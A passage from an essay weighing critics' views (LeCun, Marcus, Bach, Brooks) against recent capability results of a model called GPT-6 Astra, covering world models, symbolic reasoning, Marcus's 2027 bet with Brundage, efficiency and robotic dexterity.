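Yann LeCun thinks the missing part is a *world model*, an internal model that predicts how the physical world will change and what an action will do to it. He argues that text contains too little information about either. He left Meta at the end of 2025 to start a company that builds such models. Astra constructs models of the games it plays, which shows that a language model can build a world model of some kind. But those games follow a few logical rules on a grid, so they are much simpler to model than a real kitchen. LeCun would also expect the models' trouble with positions and overlapping objects in pictures.

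Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has long argued that neural networks need explicit symbols and rules. In September, his *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026) called it "extraordinarily vindicating" that Astra writes symbolic descriptions of its surroundings. By his own account, the ability he had asked for has appeared, at least in some form, and he now says the key question is how robust it is. Kelly and colleagues' results suggest that he is right to worry about robustness, but only about two months later, GPT-6.2 Astra's strict score was nine points higher than GPT-6 Astra's.

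Marcus has also made a bet that will test his view. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists ten tasks, and Marcus bet Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, that AI won't be able to do at least eight of them by then. Marcus pays $2,000 if it can, and Brundage pays $20,000 if it can't. At those odds, Brundage breaks even only if his chance of winning is about 91%. Marcus wrote in September that, as far as he knew, no AI had yet done any of the ten. Two of them now look achievable. One is learning the basics of almost any new video game within hours, which resembles ARC-AGI-3. The other is translating proofs from ordinary mathematical language into a form a computer can check, and Astra has already formalized a result on the Navier–Stokes equations that a stronger OpenAI model had found. The list also includes writing books worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, and the judges will find it harder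 to agree on whether AI has done that.

Joscha Bach, one of the early AGI researchers, objects that today's systems are inefficient. He told Musser that a truly intelligent system would be more compact than a person, would have read far less, and would still learn and reason better. Few people would pass this test, so it is a strange requirement for *human-level* AI, but the complaint about efficiency is reasonable. Astra used fewer moves than most people on ARC-AGI-3, but the run that scored 62.7% cost about $26,000.

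Brooks doubts that one missing idea would be enough. In a 1988 article that he reposted with a commentary in 2025, he described intelligence as "a vast, complex collection of simpler processes" that researchers would have to unlock one by one. A single training method has succeeded at many tasks, which counts against his view, as it does against Hanson's. The remaining weaknesses fit his view better, since more reasoning fixed the mistakes in math but not the ones in vision, and progress in either area doesn't give a model a lasting memory. In 1962, a Stanford professor hoped that neural networks would adapt continually, and Brooks adds in his commentary that language models still don't.

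In another 2025 post, Brooks argued that humanoid robots won't become dexterous by watching videos of people, because videos leave out the sense of touch. None of the results on proofs, games or research tasks measures dexterity. In a well-known test attributed to Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, a machine has to walk into an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee. A model that can only read, write and look at pictures can't attempt it.
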